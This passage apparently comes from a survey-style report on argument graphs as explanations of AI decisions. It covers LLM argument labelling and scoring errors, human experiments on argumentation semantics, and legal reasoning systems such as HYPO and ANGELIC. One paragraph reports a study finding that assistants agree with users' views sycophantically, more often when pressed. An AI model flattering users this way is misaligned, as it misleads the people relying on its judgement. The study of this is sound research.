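The senior doctor's view is an argument from expert opinion. The standard critical questions for that scheme include whether the expert's field is relevant and whether other experts agree. Nobody can challenge the view on those grounds because the system recorded it only as a lower score for b, not as an argument.

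Even when a system writes an objection, the objection may be poor. Ajjour and colleagues had three people rate counterarguments by four open models on a scale from 1 to 5. Even after training on this task, the best model, Mistral 22B, scored 3.5 for how well it countered the original argument and 2.7 for relevance. If an option faces only weak objections, it will look better defended than it is.

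### Which arguments count as attacks

A model can write the right argument and link it wrongly. Argument c, that the reading came from another patient's sample, never states that b is mistaken. With b at 0.7 and c at 0.6, the effect of c depends on how the model labels it:

| Label for c's relation to b | Strength of b | Strength of a | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (correct) | 0.28 | 0.76 | Give the drug |
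| Unrelated | 0.70 | 0.55 | Give the drug |
| Support | 0.88 | 0.46 | Withhold the drug |

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) lists misreading implicit criticism as one of the errors found across models. The best model tested, GPT-5.2, was 91.9% accurate on a collection where every argument was either for or against a thesis, and 78.0% accurate on another where a sentence could also contain no argument.

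Results also varied with the wording of the prompt. Pietroń and colleagues used four prompts that differed in length and in whether the model had to answer with a letter or a word. Methods such as rephrasing the prompt and taking a vote typically raised accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points. A hospital could likewise run all four prompts on each arrow and have a person check any arrow that receives different labels.

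Relations between two arguments in a real debate are harder to label. Cunningham and colleagues tested models on 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament, asking whether the relation in each pair was attack, support or neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 74% accurate. Two human coders with expertise in EU politics labelled each pair, and a third resolved their disagreements. Overall agreement between the coders was 76.6%, so the labels for many pairs are disputed. An arrow in the graph for one of these pairs presents one reading of the debate as fact.

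Small models with special training can do much worse on unfamiliar text. In the same test, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained on eight collections of labelled arguments was 21% accurate, below the 33% expected from random guessing. This is probably because such models learn shortcuts specific to their training collections. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested four earlier language models on 17 collections and found that they had learned such shortcuts, which helped less on other collections. A hospital therefore can't rely on a model's published accuracy on debates to predict how well the model will label medical notes.

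Labelling errors also accumulate across a graph. The drug case has only three relations, but if each label had an independent 74% chance of being right, all three would be right only 41% of the time. Pipelines that ask a model for "an argument against the drug" avoid this labelling step, because the request determines the arrow. But the response gets an attack arrow even if it does not count against the drug.

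Some systems use the model's confidence to decide whether to draw an arrow. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026), the model estimates the probabilities that one argument attacks another, supports it or is unrelated to it. The system draws an attack arrow only if the probability of attack exceeds the other two combined by more than a set threshold, and it applies the same test to support. If the model gives c a 70% chance of attacking b, the margin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the system draws the arrow if the threshold is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5. Alfano and colleagues call the method a simple heuristic. An auditor would need the threshold and the rejected arrows as well as the final graph.

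### What the scores measure

An argument's base score can vary for reasons unrelated to its merit, such as its wording. Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of wording by having GPT-5 reword arguments without changing their meaning. When they prompted Qwen3-8B for scores, the average variance between versions of the same argument was 0.013, a typical deviation of about 0.11. In the drug case without c, raising the score of b, the kidney objection, from 0.7 to just over 0.8 reverses the decision, so a different wording could be enough to reverse it. The scoring models that Freedman and colleagues trained reduced the variance to between 0.005 and 0.008, a typical deviation of 0.07 to 0.09.

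The same researchers tested whether the scores put arguments in the right order of strength. They used sets of four arguments that GPT-5 had written from strongest to weakest, and kept only the sets that Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice put in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement with that order:

| Scoring method | Rank correlation | Accuracy, first test set | Accuracy, AVeriTeC |
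|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.878 | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 0.709 | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Trained on verdicts, ranking and consistency | 0.921 | 58.4% | 46.6% |

Both trained versions in the table learned from arguments written by GPT-5. Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy but made the scores less reliable as a guide to argument strength. On the first test set, the scorer that ranked the arguments best was no more accurate than the untrained one. These results support the earlier suspicion that a scorer trained on verdicts alone may be judging the claim more than the arguments. On AVeriTeC, though, the scorer with the better ranking was just as accurate, so accuracy and good ranking do not always conflict. The reference order used to assess the rankings comes from language models, not people.

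Comparisons with human judgement are less encouraging. Ajjour and colleagues concluded that assessing an argument's quality was the hardest of the five skills they tested, based partly on how little larger models improved on smaller ones. GPT-4.1 reached an F1 score of at most 0.48 on quality assessment, compared with 0.66 on tasks such as recognising which side an argument takes. A model may therefore correctly classify b as an argument against the drug but give it the wrong weight.

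Designers also disagree about how to obtain a score. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) compared four methods in the ArgLLM pipeline. The simplest prompts the model to rate its confidence in the argument. The other three generate ten samples and measure their agreement in different ways. Direct prompting gave the best accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and graph settings, and was never significantly worse than the best method. In one case it was 65.6% accurate, compared with 52.6% for the next-best method. Zhou and colleagues used small models and ran each experiment once.

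Alfano and colleagues adjust the prompted score by how predictable the argument's wording is, given the preceding text. They rescale predictability so that the least expected argument in the debate gets 0 and the most expected gets 1, then compute

base score = prompted score × (1 + predictability − average predictability),

and limit the result to between 0 and 1. If c has a prompted score of 0.6 and a predictability of 0.2, and the average is 0.6, its base score falls to 0.36. Alfano and colleagues report that this spreads the scores more meaningfully than prompting alone. But a mix-up of samples is an unexpected event, and the formula would mark it down for that reason, however good the evidence for it. Two hospitals could thus publish identical arguments with different scores, because one score measures confidence and the other partly measures how ordinary the argument sounds.

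### The starting score and the final step

An option's starting score, before any arguments are counted, can determine much of the decision. When Han and colleagues used a neutral starting score of 0.5 in their debate system instead of a model's estimate, accuracy fell from 78.41% to 74.75%. At least 80 of the 2,186 verdicts must therefore have changed, and probably more, since some changes would have cancelled out. In those cases, the stated arguments alone did not lead to the published verdict. When the estimate came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also wrote the arguments, instead of Perplexity Decider, accuracy was 75.30%, barely better than with the neutral score.

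Under DF-QuAD, an auditor can calculate how far the starting score had settled a case. Let τ be the starting score and d the total support minus the total attack. If τ is below 0.5, the final strength reaches 0.5 only if

τ + (1 − τ) × d ≥ 0.5, which means d ≥ (0.5 − τ)/(1 − τ).

An argument that starts at 0.2 reaches a strength of 0.5 only if support exceeds attack by at least 0.375. The formula is symmetrical, so an argument that starts at 0.8 falls below 0.5 only if attack exceeds support by more than 0.375.

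In one of Han and colleagues' cases, the system had to judge whether the side in favour of performance-enhancing drugs in sport had gained more audience support in a debate. Perplexity Decider gave this claim an unfavourable initial score of 0.385, and the arguments in the graph raised it to 0.526, which led to the correct verdict. The graph included two rebuttals questioning whether the other side's emotional stories would win over undecided listeners. Without the arrows from these rebuttals, the score was 0.492 and the verdict was wrong. An auditor can therefore establish that the verdict depended on the rebuttals, but not why Decider's initial score was 0.385.

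In other cases the arguments contribute almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues tested Gemma 2 on common misconceptions and scored its arguments with a sampling method called semantic entropy. Accuracy was 51.6%, about the same as guessing, with one layer of arguments and a neutral starting score. It rose to 74.6%, the highest Gemma result on that dataset, when the starting score was the model's own estimate. A reader who saw an argument on each side, two scores and a verdict that was usually right could easily credit the arguments with accuracy that came from the starting score.

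If a language model gives the final answer, even procedural faithfulness is lost. Han and colleagues tested this by giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash the complete two-layer graph, with its arrows, scores and starting estimate, and asking for a verdict. The model was 75.07% accurate, compared with 78.41% when the program computed the verdict from the same graph. The two methods must have disagreed in at least 73 cases. Given only the text of the arguments, the model was 73.92% accurate.

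Their fact-checking system, in which a language model also gives the final answer, provides similar evidence. On one dataset, adding the list of passages that the grounded semantics had accepted to the model's input lowered its accuracy from 78.23% to 76.72%. When the input also included the passages' credibility scores, accuracy rose to 80.33%. The model evidently uses the accepted set as one more piece of information to interpret.

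### Graphs and chains of thought on equal terms

A fair comparison has to include how each record comes about as well as what it contains:

| | Chain of thought | Argument graph with a computed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the decision | The model may or may not rely on the text | The decision follows from the graph |
| What a reader can inspect | Full sentences, including doubts and abandoned ideas | Short arguments, arrows and scores |
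| Where an influence can go unstated | Anywhere in the model's computation | In the writing, labelling and scoring of arguments, and in the starting score |
| Effect of an edit | The model may follow the change or disregard it | The program recomputes every strength |

In the case of the senior doctor, a chain of thought might well disclose more than a bare score of 0.7, since such hints are mentioned in many chains. A designer could ask the scoring model to explain each score, but the explanation would also be model-written reasoning, and auditors would have to test it in the same way.

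Chains of thought also have some measured value as explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models' explanations help a second model predict their behaviour. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusion held when chains of thought replaced the explanations written for users. No comparable measurement seems to exist for argument graphs. A reader can use a graph to work out exactly what will happen if a score in it changes, but the language model writes a new graph for the next patient, and the old graph may be a poor guide to the new one's contents.

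*Latent Debate* (2025) tries to bring the graph closer to the model's computation. Each node represents a word or part of a word at a particular layer of the network, and a custom semantics combines the nodes' strengths into a true-or-false prediction. This avoids relying on arguments that the model has written about itself. But the graph is a surrogate for the model, so researchers still have to show how closely the two match. A doctor also cannot dispute a node as they can a kidney reading.

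### Whether people can locate and correct the errors

Advocates of argumentation such as Vasileiou and colleagues can accept all these findings and reply that errors in a graph are at least easier to locate and correct. A doctor who thinks 0.7 is too low for the kidney objection can change it to 0.9, and the program will withhold the drug again. With a chain of thought, a doctor who objects to a sentence has to rely on the model to take the objection into account.

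The reply is convincing for errors that appear in the graph. In Cunningham and colleagues' graph of Claude Sonnet's summary, one of the arguments labelled as supporting the programme to improve regulation is a sentence that describes how a member characterised the report under debate and does not mention the programme. Anyone who reads the sentence beside its arrow can question the label and see how the result changes without it.

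It is less convincing for missing arguments and distorted scores. A reader can notice that the drug interaction is missing only if they already know about it, and the graph doesn't show that the 0.7 used to be 0.9. Correcting the score also doesn't remove the cause of the distortion. The doctor may correct this decision without learning about the senior colleague's remark, and similar remarks in other patients' files will still affect the model's scores.

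Challenges can introduce errors too, especially if a language model responds to them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics. The median rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with the user whatever the user's view, was 50% under direct questioning and 79% when the user argued with the assistant. Persistence does not change how a fixed rule works, but programs such as *ArgLLM-App* let users add arguments. If a language model scores an added argument and has information showing that the user wrote it, the same tendency could raise the score. Designers can reduce this risk by hiding who wrote each argument from the scoring model.

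## Experiments with people who read argument-based explanations

An error in an argument graph is easy to correct only if somebody notices it. To notice it, the reader has to see which arguments count against which, work out what follows from them, and spot the one that is wrong. Researchers have tested the first two abilities in several experiments, mostly with students and short sets of arguments, but they know much less about how well readers spot the wrong argument.

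### Whether an answered objection loses its force

In the original drug case, c defeats b, and Dung's semantics then accepts a as fully as if nobody had raised b. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether people do the same. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave them six sets of arguments like this one:

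- A: Mary doesn't limit her phone use, so she has a large phone bill.
- B: Mary has a speech disorder, so she limits her phone use.
- C: Mary is a singer, so she has no speech disorder.

Participants saw argument A alone, then with an objection, B, and then with both B and a reply to it, C. Each time, they rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating was 5.9 for A alone, 4.0 with B, and 5.2 with B and C. The reply therefore restored a little under two-thirds of the lost confidence.

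Rahwan and colleagues suggest that hearing one objection prompts people to think of others. Their own check of the materials allows a simpler explanation, that B kept much of its force after people read C. In that check, a separate group of 18 people rated B's conclusion at 5.1 on its own and 4.1 after reading C. A semantics with numerical strengths produces the same pattern. If a has a base score of 0.5 and no supporters, DF-QuAD gives it a strength of 0.5 alone, 0.15 when b attacks it at 0.7, and 0.36 once c, at 0.6, has weakened b.

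The researchers advise against having software raise objections when it argues with people, even objections it can answer. An auditor, however, needs to see those objections. A hospital that designed its explanations to win patients' agreement would have a reason to leave out both b and c. If it did, the auditor would never learn that the decision depended on whose sample it was.

In a second experiment, with 47 people, some participants saw two defenders that contradicted each other. In one set, the argument that Cody is a bird was answered by one argument that Cody is a rabbit and another that Cody is a cat. As in the example of the two laboratory clerks, the preferred semantics accepts the defended argument and the grounded semantics does not. Confidence recovered about as well with two contradictory defenders as with one. Rahwan and colleagues count this in favour of the preferred semantics,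 but each group had only about two dozen people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

A more serious doubt is whether participants understood the attacks between arguments as Rahwan and colleagues had intended. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed the same arguments to 27 students and 14 specialists in argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the specialists read the attacks as running one way, as intended. Most thought the arguments attacked each other. If the attacks were mutual, neither semantics would accept A in every extension, even with a single defender, and the ratings could not favour one semantics over the other.

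### Which semantics people follow

For their main experiment, Cramer and Guillaume chose arguments that the pilot participants had mostly read as intended. They gave these arguments to 130 students at the University of Luxembourg. The students marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed their answers in groups of three to five, and then answered again individually. In one set of arguments, two studies from 2011 both correct an earlier paper that denied amylase was an enzyme, but they disagree about whether amylase is biologically active.

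The preferred semantics accepts that amylase is an enzyme, and so did the students. On the arguments where the preferred and grounded semantics differ, the preferred semantics predicted 100% of the answers for scientific material, 97.5% for material about a calculation tool and 67.5% for news reports. The grounded semantics predicted 0%, 2.5% and 27.5%, respectively. Each figure comes from 20 students in five groups who had just discussed the question, so the answers were far from independent.

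If doctors reason as these students did, most would expect the hospital to give the drug when the two clerks disagree, even if its system uses the grounded semantics. A reader who sees only the graph could therefore predict the wrong decision, which is a reason to print the semantics and the resulting labels beside the graph.

The experiment also included a graph in which three arguments formed a ring, each attacking the next. All three also attacked B, which attacked A. The grounded and preferred semantics leave all five arguments undecided. A less common semantics called CF2 accepts one member of the ring at a time. Whichever one it accepts defeats B, so A is always accepted. Of the students' answers about A and B, 56% matched CF2, 12% matched the other two semantics and 32% matched none of the three. Only 25 students saw this graph, in a single version. *Reasoning on conflicting information*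 (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022), a later article on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that when the students drew the attacks themselves, their arrows matched the predictions of ASPIC+.

The preferred semantics did less well on harder material. In a 2019 technical report, *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*, Cramer and Guillaume describe an experiment with 61 students and 12 graphs of three to eight arguments. The students had to find buried treasure on an imaginary island whose inhabitants accused one another of being untrustworthy. They saw each set of arguments both as text and as a graph. The table shows how often three of the semantics predicted their answers:

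| Semantics | All 61 students | 49 students with mostly coherent answers | 27 of those 49 who departed from the grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |

An answer was coherent if it followed rules that all the semantics share, such as rejecting an argument that an accepted argument attacks. Much of the grounded semantics' success comes from leaving 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" every time would have matched it 80% of the time. Cramer and Guillaume think many students did something similar because the task was demanding. The last column leaves out the students who agreed most with the grounded semantics, which puts that semantics at a disadvantage but makes the comparison of the other two fairer.

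The students had also just seen worked examples explaining when to accept or reject an argument. The results therefore show how well people apply these rules after brief instruction, not how they would reason without it. A newly trained auditor would be in roughly the same position as the students.

A designer cannot choose a semantics only by how well it fits human judgement. Cramer and Guillaume point out that CF2 violates the closure postulate when combined with ASPIC+, so a system could accept conclusions without accepting what strictly follows from them. *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* (2023) proposes a semantics designed with human judgement in mind. The choice of semantics may matter less for simpler material. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren found that people's judgements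 of arguments in plain English matched the formal result in most cases.

### How people read attacks and supports

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided which arguments attacked which. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, let the participants decide. They recruited people online and accepted only the survey entries that passed tests of language, attention and comprehension. About half passed, which left 69 participants. Forty participants judged each of two dialogues about flu vaccines, and 11 people judged both. At each of a dialogue's five steps, participants rated their agreement with every statement on a seven-level scale and labelled the relations between statements.

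Polberg and Hunter compared these labels with the smallest set of attacks they had intended the dialogue to contain. In the first dialogue, about whether hospital staff need flu shots, no more than half of the participants found all the intended attacks at any step. At the last step 30% did, and only 7 of the 40 found them all at every step. Most people could see that two statements were related, but many had trouble identifying how.

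The disagreement began with the first exchange. One speaker claims that hospital staff do not need flu shots, and the other replies that staff are often exposed to the virus, so the shots would benefit them. Eighteen participants labelled the reply a reason against the first claim, and 18 labelled it a reason for that claim. Most chose "against" at later steps, and Polberg and Hunter attribute the split to initial confusion about the task. Such a mistake can still matter, since labelling c as supporting b instead of attacking it was enough to reverse the drug decision.

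These results favour showing readers the arrows over leaving them to infer them from text. They also make it harder to define a correct reading, because participants often saw supports that the researchers had not intended, and defence did not explain all of them. A record that contains only attacks may therefore omit relations that its readers consider obvious.

People also relied on their own knowledge, which they did not always disclose, and new, correct information did not necessarily change their minds. Cramer and Guillaume met the same problem in 2018, when one of their invented news reports said that Donald Trump had shot a lion. Every semantics accepted the argument for that claim, but only 40% of the students did. Cramer and Guillaume later chose the treasure island scenario partly to keep such knowledge out.

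Using imaginary islands makes sense for a test of semantics, but it keeps readers from drawing on knowledge of the subject, which an auditor most needs. A doctor who reads the drug graph, for example, has to know that a kidney limit meant for long courses of treatment may not apply to a single dose. These experiments can show whether people follow the arrows in a graph, but not whether they would notice a false premise.

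### How large a graph people can use

Even small graphs became harder to read as they grew. In Rahwan and colleagues' second experiment, participants rated their understanding at 4.6 out of 7 with one defender and 4.0 with two. The last step of the flu-shot dialogue brought the number of statements to six, or 15 possible pairs, and fewer people found all the intended attacks at that step than at any other, though fatigue may explain part of that result. In the treasure island scenario, many students seem to have coped with complexity by leaving everything undecided, which would be of little use to a doctor who has to act.

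The graphs in these experiments on semantics had at most eight arguments. The public version of the ArgLLM pipeline allows up to 72, so the experiments do not show that people could check a graph of that size.

Designers can choose to show only part of a graph. Borg and Bex note that people usually prefer explanations with fewer elements, and give this as a reason to select a minimal set of arguments. If two accepted arguments attack a third, a minimal explanation for rejecting the third mentions only one of them. This is easier to read but can mislead someone who wants to contest the decision. A patient who learns only about the kidney reading might pay for a new test, get a normal result, and then find that the hospital still withholds the drug because it interacts with another medicine. An explanation meant to help someone challenge a decision should list every argument they would have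 to defeat.

Interactive displays avoid some of this loss by keeping the full graph available. Rago's *A Little of That Human Touch* describes explanations of a text classifier in which users select an argument to highlight the words that support it. Users see less at once, but an auditor may still have to open every part to confirm that nothing is missing.

### Liking an explanation and understanding it

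Much of the evidence that argumentative explanations help people comes from recommender systems. Rago summarises a 2021 experiment in which a film recommender explained its choices in text, in a table or through a conversation. Users understood and trusted the system more with all three formats, though they differed in which format they preferred. As Rago describes it, the comparison was with users before they had seen any explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that the argumentative content helped more than another kind of explanation would have.

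*Argumentation based explanations* compares argumentative explanations with other methods in a film recommender. Users rated the argumentative explanations higher for quality and for giving enough information, and they were more satisfied with the system. The benefit seemed to apply only to people with an intuitive style of thinking, who relied more on explanations in complex decisions than people with a rational style did. Auditing calls for the rational style, so these results may not carry over to auditors. The ratings also measure only users' opinions of the explanations, and the stakes were low because a bad film recommendation does little harm.

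A healthcare experiment separates the content of an explanation from its format. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Members of the public and medical students read about fictional patients, each with a risk estimate and an explanation of it. The explanations did not use argument graphs. They used one of two methods for measuring how much each fact about the patient contributed:

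- *SHAP* approximates the Shapley values described earlier, and participants saw its results as a chart.
- *Occlusion-1* resets one fact at a time to a healthy baseline and reports how much the risk changes. Participants saw its results as a chart or as text.

Participants found Occlusion-1 easier to understand and trusted it more. But when the researchers separated the formats, only the text version beat the SHAP chart, which suggests people were responding mainly to the text. An experiment that compares an argument graph with a chain of thought has the same problem, since one is a diagram and the other is prose. Researchers would have to present both in the same format to isolate the effect of the argumentation.

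Readers could also misread the clearly worded Occlusion-1 explanation for one fictional patient, whose estimated risk is 31.9%. According to the text, difficulty swallowing increased her risk by 30.8%, her age by 28.7%, and three other factors by a combined 51.1%. These increases total more than 110% because the method calculates each one while leaving the other factors in place, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that the factors add up to the risk.

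For this reason the researchers measured comprehension objectively as well as asking people how well they understood. They cite an earlier experiment by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations but misinterpreted them more often than textual ones. They also cite Schmude and colleagues, who found that people understood dialogues and interactive explanations better than textual ones. This finding is encouraging for systems that let a doctor question a decision one objection at a time, although it is only indirect evidence about argument graphs.

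### Catching a wrong decision

A person can understand an explanation perfectly and still accept a wrong decision. Suppose a system makes the right decision about the drug in 85 of 100 cases, and a doctor working alone in 80. With the graph, the doctor rejects 9 of the system's 15 wrong recommendations but also 10 of its 85 right ones. Together they are right in 84 cases, better than the doctor alone but slightly worse than the system alone. A doctor who trusts the system completely would be right in 85 cases but catch none of its errors. Researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes using ratings of trust and satisfaction.

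Dejl and colleagues showed that correcting a graph can improve a system's decisions. They chose a version of their system with moderate performance, built on a small open model. It wrongly ranked radiotherapy and surgery above the drug temozolomide for one patient. They adjusted several base scores in the general graph for radiotherapy and clarified the descriptions of two of the surgery parameters. The system then gave fully correct recommendations for that patient and did substantially better on the rest of the test cases.

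The system's designers made these corrections, and they knew the right answer. The case study therefore shows that the mechanism works, but not that a doctor could find the faulty scores or would know that anything was wrong. The designers also reworded descriptions outside the graph as part of the repair, which a doctor could not have done if allowed to edit only arguments and scores.

Advocates acknowledge that the main benefits remain unmeasured. Vasileiou and colleagues point out that current benchmarks test isolated tasks, such as extracting arguments from text, and not extended work between a person and a system. They list what researchers still need to find out:

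- whether the system saves time, or whether inspecting and correcting its arguments takes longer than working independently
- whether people and the system together make fewer errors, and justify their decisions better, than either does alone
- how easily people can find and correct mistakes, and whether the corrections carry through the rest of the reasoning
- whether the system reduces or increases mental effort.

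They describe adapting existing evaluations of human-AI interaction to contestable argumentation systems as a big open challenge. Rago also writes that the claimed advantages for users still need testing in user studies. Results for other kinds of explanation are mixed. Among the healthcare studies that Rago, Palfi and colleagues review, one found that interactive explanations improved professionals' accuracy, while another found that showing intensive care doctors the most important factors did not help with prescribing.

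A direct test would give doctors the same mix of right and wrong recommendations, either alone, with a chain of thought, or with an argument graph. Researchers would record how many errors the doctors caught, how many right recommendations they overturned, and how long they took. Some of the planted errors should be missing arguments, such as an unmentioned drug interaction, because a test limited to errors visible in the graph would exaggerate the graph's value.

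## Argument-based systems in law

Researchers began building programs that construct legal arguments in the 1980s. Law is well suited to this work because courts already have to give reasons. The losing party needs them to decide whether to appeal, and the public needs them to scrutinise the verdict. Researchers can also test their programs against thousands of published judgments that include the court's reasons.

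### Arguing from precedent

Much of this research describes a case by its factors, features that each favour one side or the other. The most studied example is US trade secret law. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of that law, lists points for a court to consider, such as how well the owner guarded the information and how easily others could duplicate it. No single point decides the matter. Most disputes have factors on both sides, and earlier judgments show how courts have weighed them.

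Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, take an example from *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a 1987 Alabama case about a cocktail recipe. The court gave more weight to the owner's efforts to keep the recipe secret than to the ease with which others could have worked it out. Now suppose a bakery sues a rival for copying its bread recipe. The table compares the two cases, leaving out the other factors in *Mason*:

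| Factor | Favours | *Mason* | Bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner guarded the recipe | Owner | Yes | Yes |
| Others could easily duplicate it | Copier | Yes | Yes |
| A magazine had printed it | Copier | No | Yes |

HYPO, a program by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, argues about such cases in three steps. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, summarise them as citing a case, contesting it and rebutting the objection:

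1. *Cite.* The bakery cites *Mason*, where the owner had also guarded a recipe that was easy to duplicate, and won.
2. *Distinguish.* The rival answers that no magazine had printed the recipe in *Mason*.
3. *Reply.* The bakery replies that the magazine listed the ingredients without the quantities, so the important part stayed secret.

The rival's distinction attacks the bakery's first argument, and the bakery's reply attacks the distinction. The graph has the same shape as the one for the original drug case, so the argument from *Mason* is accepted under Dung's semantics. If the rival then finds a second magazine that printed the quantities, an argument based on it defeats the reply, and the bakery's case fails.

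In later formal models, such as John Horty's, a precedent forces a result if the new case is at least as favourable to the winning side as the old one was. Without the magazine, the bakery would have every factor that helped the owner in *Mason*, and the rival would have no extra factor, so a court that followed *Mason* would have to find for the bakery. Because of the magazine, *Mason* supports the bakery's claim but does not force the result.

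CATO, which Vincent Aleven developed in the 1990s to teach law students, arranges the factors in a hierarchy under more abstract ones. Students can use the hierarchy to play down a distinction between cases. The bakery could argue that the magazine only shows that outsiders could get the recipe, and that the court in *Mason* had already accepted that possibility.

### From factors to a verdict

Factors are only one layer of a legal decision. Collenette and colleagues describe a court moving from evidence to accepted facts, then to factors, then to the issues in dispute, and finally to the outcome. People can disagree at each step. In another trade secrets case, *Technicon v. Curtis 1000*, an attempt to duplicate a product had taken more than 2,000 hours without producing a fully working version. The court held that the information was not easy to obtain. A program given the factor "others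 could duplicate it" as input would have missed this dispute.

Abstract dialectical frameworks, which Gerhard Brewka and Stefan Woltran introduced in 2010, can represent several of these layers in one graph. In Dung's frameworks, the same rule applies to every argument: it is accepted only if all its attackers are rejected. In an abstract dialectical framework, each node has its own acceptance condition, which depends only on the nodes directly below it. The condition might require all of those nodes to be accepted, at least one of them, or a weighted sum above some threshold.

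The ANGELIC method represents a field of law as an argumentation framework. Developers put the outcome at the top, then the issues, then the factors, and finally questions for the user at the bottom. The user answers each question with yes, no or a number between 0 and 1, and the program works up from these answers to the outcome. The explanation follows the same path down from the outcome to the user's answers. Developers have also used the method commercially, with the British law firm Weightmans, for claims about hearing loss from noise at work.

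These systems derive their decisions from the arguments, so the explanation shows how the decision was actually reached. The layout also makes changes easier to control. When a new judgment alters the meaning of "easily duplicated", the developers edit only the condition for that node. The method does not cover the first step, establishing facts from the evidence, which the user must still do.

### Fair trials and the European Convention on Human Rights

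Collenette and colleagues applied ANGELIC to Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Their model counts a trial as fair and public only if six conditions hold: it took a reasonable time, the court was independent and impartial, the proceedings were public, the parties had equal opportunities, they had access to a court, and the law was certain. Each condition breaks down into questions such as whether the authorities prevented a defendant from seeing a lawyer.

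The program matched the court's decision in 97% of 40 cases, probably getting only one wrong. Machine-learning systems for the same court typically report 70% to 85%. One of them, JURI Says, publishes its predictions for new cases as the court decides them. When Collenette and colleagues checked in 2022, its overall accuracy was 59.1%, and its monthly accuracy had ranged from 48.9% to 87.2%. They attribute drops in accuracy partly to changes in the law after the training data ended.

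The 97% figure comes from a small test on different cases, and it depends on the answers people gave to the program's questions. Some of those questions come close to asking for the legal conclusion, such as "Is the case well founded?" and "Was the case conducted in a reasonable time?" To answer them, a lawyer has to make many of the judgments the court would make. Collenette and colleagues reply that machine-learning systems also depend on someone's description of the facts, and that judges often write that description after reaching their decision. This is a fair point about the comparison, but it doesn't show how the program would perform with less expert users. The developers had already met this problem in an earlier version, whose questions required considerable experience. Atkinson, Collenette and Bench-Capon describe how a specialist in the Convention helped them add intermediate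 levels to the model so that the intended users could answer its questions.

The wording of the questions needs auditing too. According to the paper, answering "yes" to whether the defendant was prevented from seeing a lawyer adds factor f40 to the case, but the printed code treats f40 as showing that nobody prevented access. This is probably a mistake in the description. If the program did work that way, it would reason correctly from the opposite of what the user meant.

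An experiment with students suggests that it is hard to determine a verdict from the facts of a case. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, paid 41 final-year students to read the facts of Article 6 cases and judge whether the court had found a violation. Their average accuracy was 50%, whereas answering "violation" every time would have scored 60%. Law students who had studied the Convention averaged 48%, no better than computer science students.

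Nineteen of the students also received an ANGELIC model of Article 6 and training in how to read it. They averaged 51%, compared with 50% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they worked faster, averaging 99 judgments each instead of 77. These students read the model as background and did not run it as a program, so the result does not contradict the 97%. It suggests that a correct set of arguments is of limited help to people who cannot tell which factors the facts establish.

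The same team later focused on admissibility, the formal test that an application must pass before the court considers its substance. About 90% of applications fail it. Fourteen lawyers who work with the court tried a web version of the tool and completed a questionnaire. Nearly all found it useful, and most thought its explanations justified its decisions and it would save them time. One asked for references to the key cases behind each reason, which would also help an auditor. The questionnaire recorded the lawyers' opinions but did not test whether they would notice a wrong answer.

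### Precedents fitted to another model's output

Precedents can also explain another model's decision. In 2021, Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma proposed a method that treats a machine-learning system's training examples as precedents. To explain the system's output for a new case, a defender cites a similar training example with the same outcome. An imaginary opponent points out differences between the two cases or cites an example with the opposite outcome, and the defender tries to show that the differences do not matter. The explanation is the set of replies with which the defender wins under the grounded semantics.

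If a neural network predicts that the bakery will win, the method could cite *Mason* and defend it with the bakery's reply about the missing quantities. It would give the same explanation even if the network had relied on the judge's name, because it uses the training data and the output without examining the network's computation. Collenette and colleagues therefore class such explanations as independently generated. The arguments justify the prediction by comparison with earlier cases but do not show what caused it.

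Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on three datasets and concluded that it may be feasible in practice. They also found that an explanation can contain too many features for a reader to use, and that a single output can have many possible explanations, so a program has to select one. An institution that could choose freely among these explanations could present the precedent that makes its decision look best.

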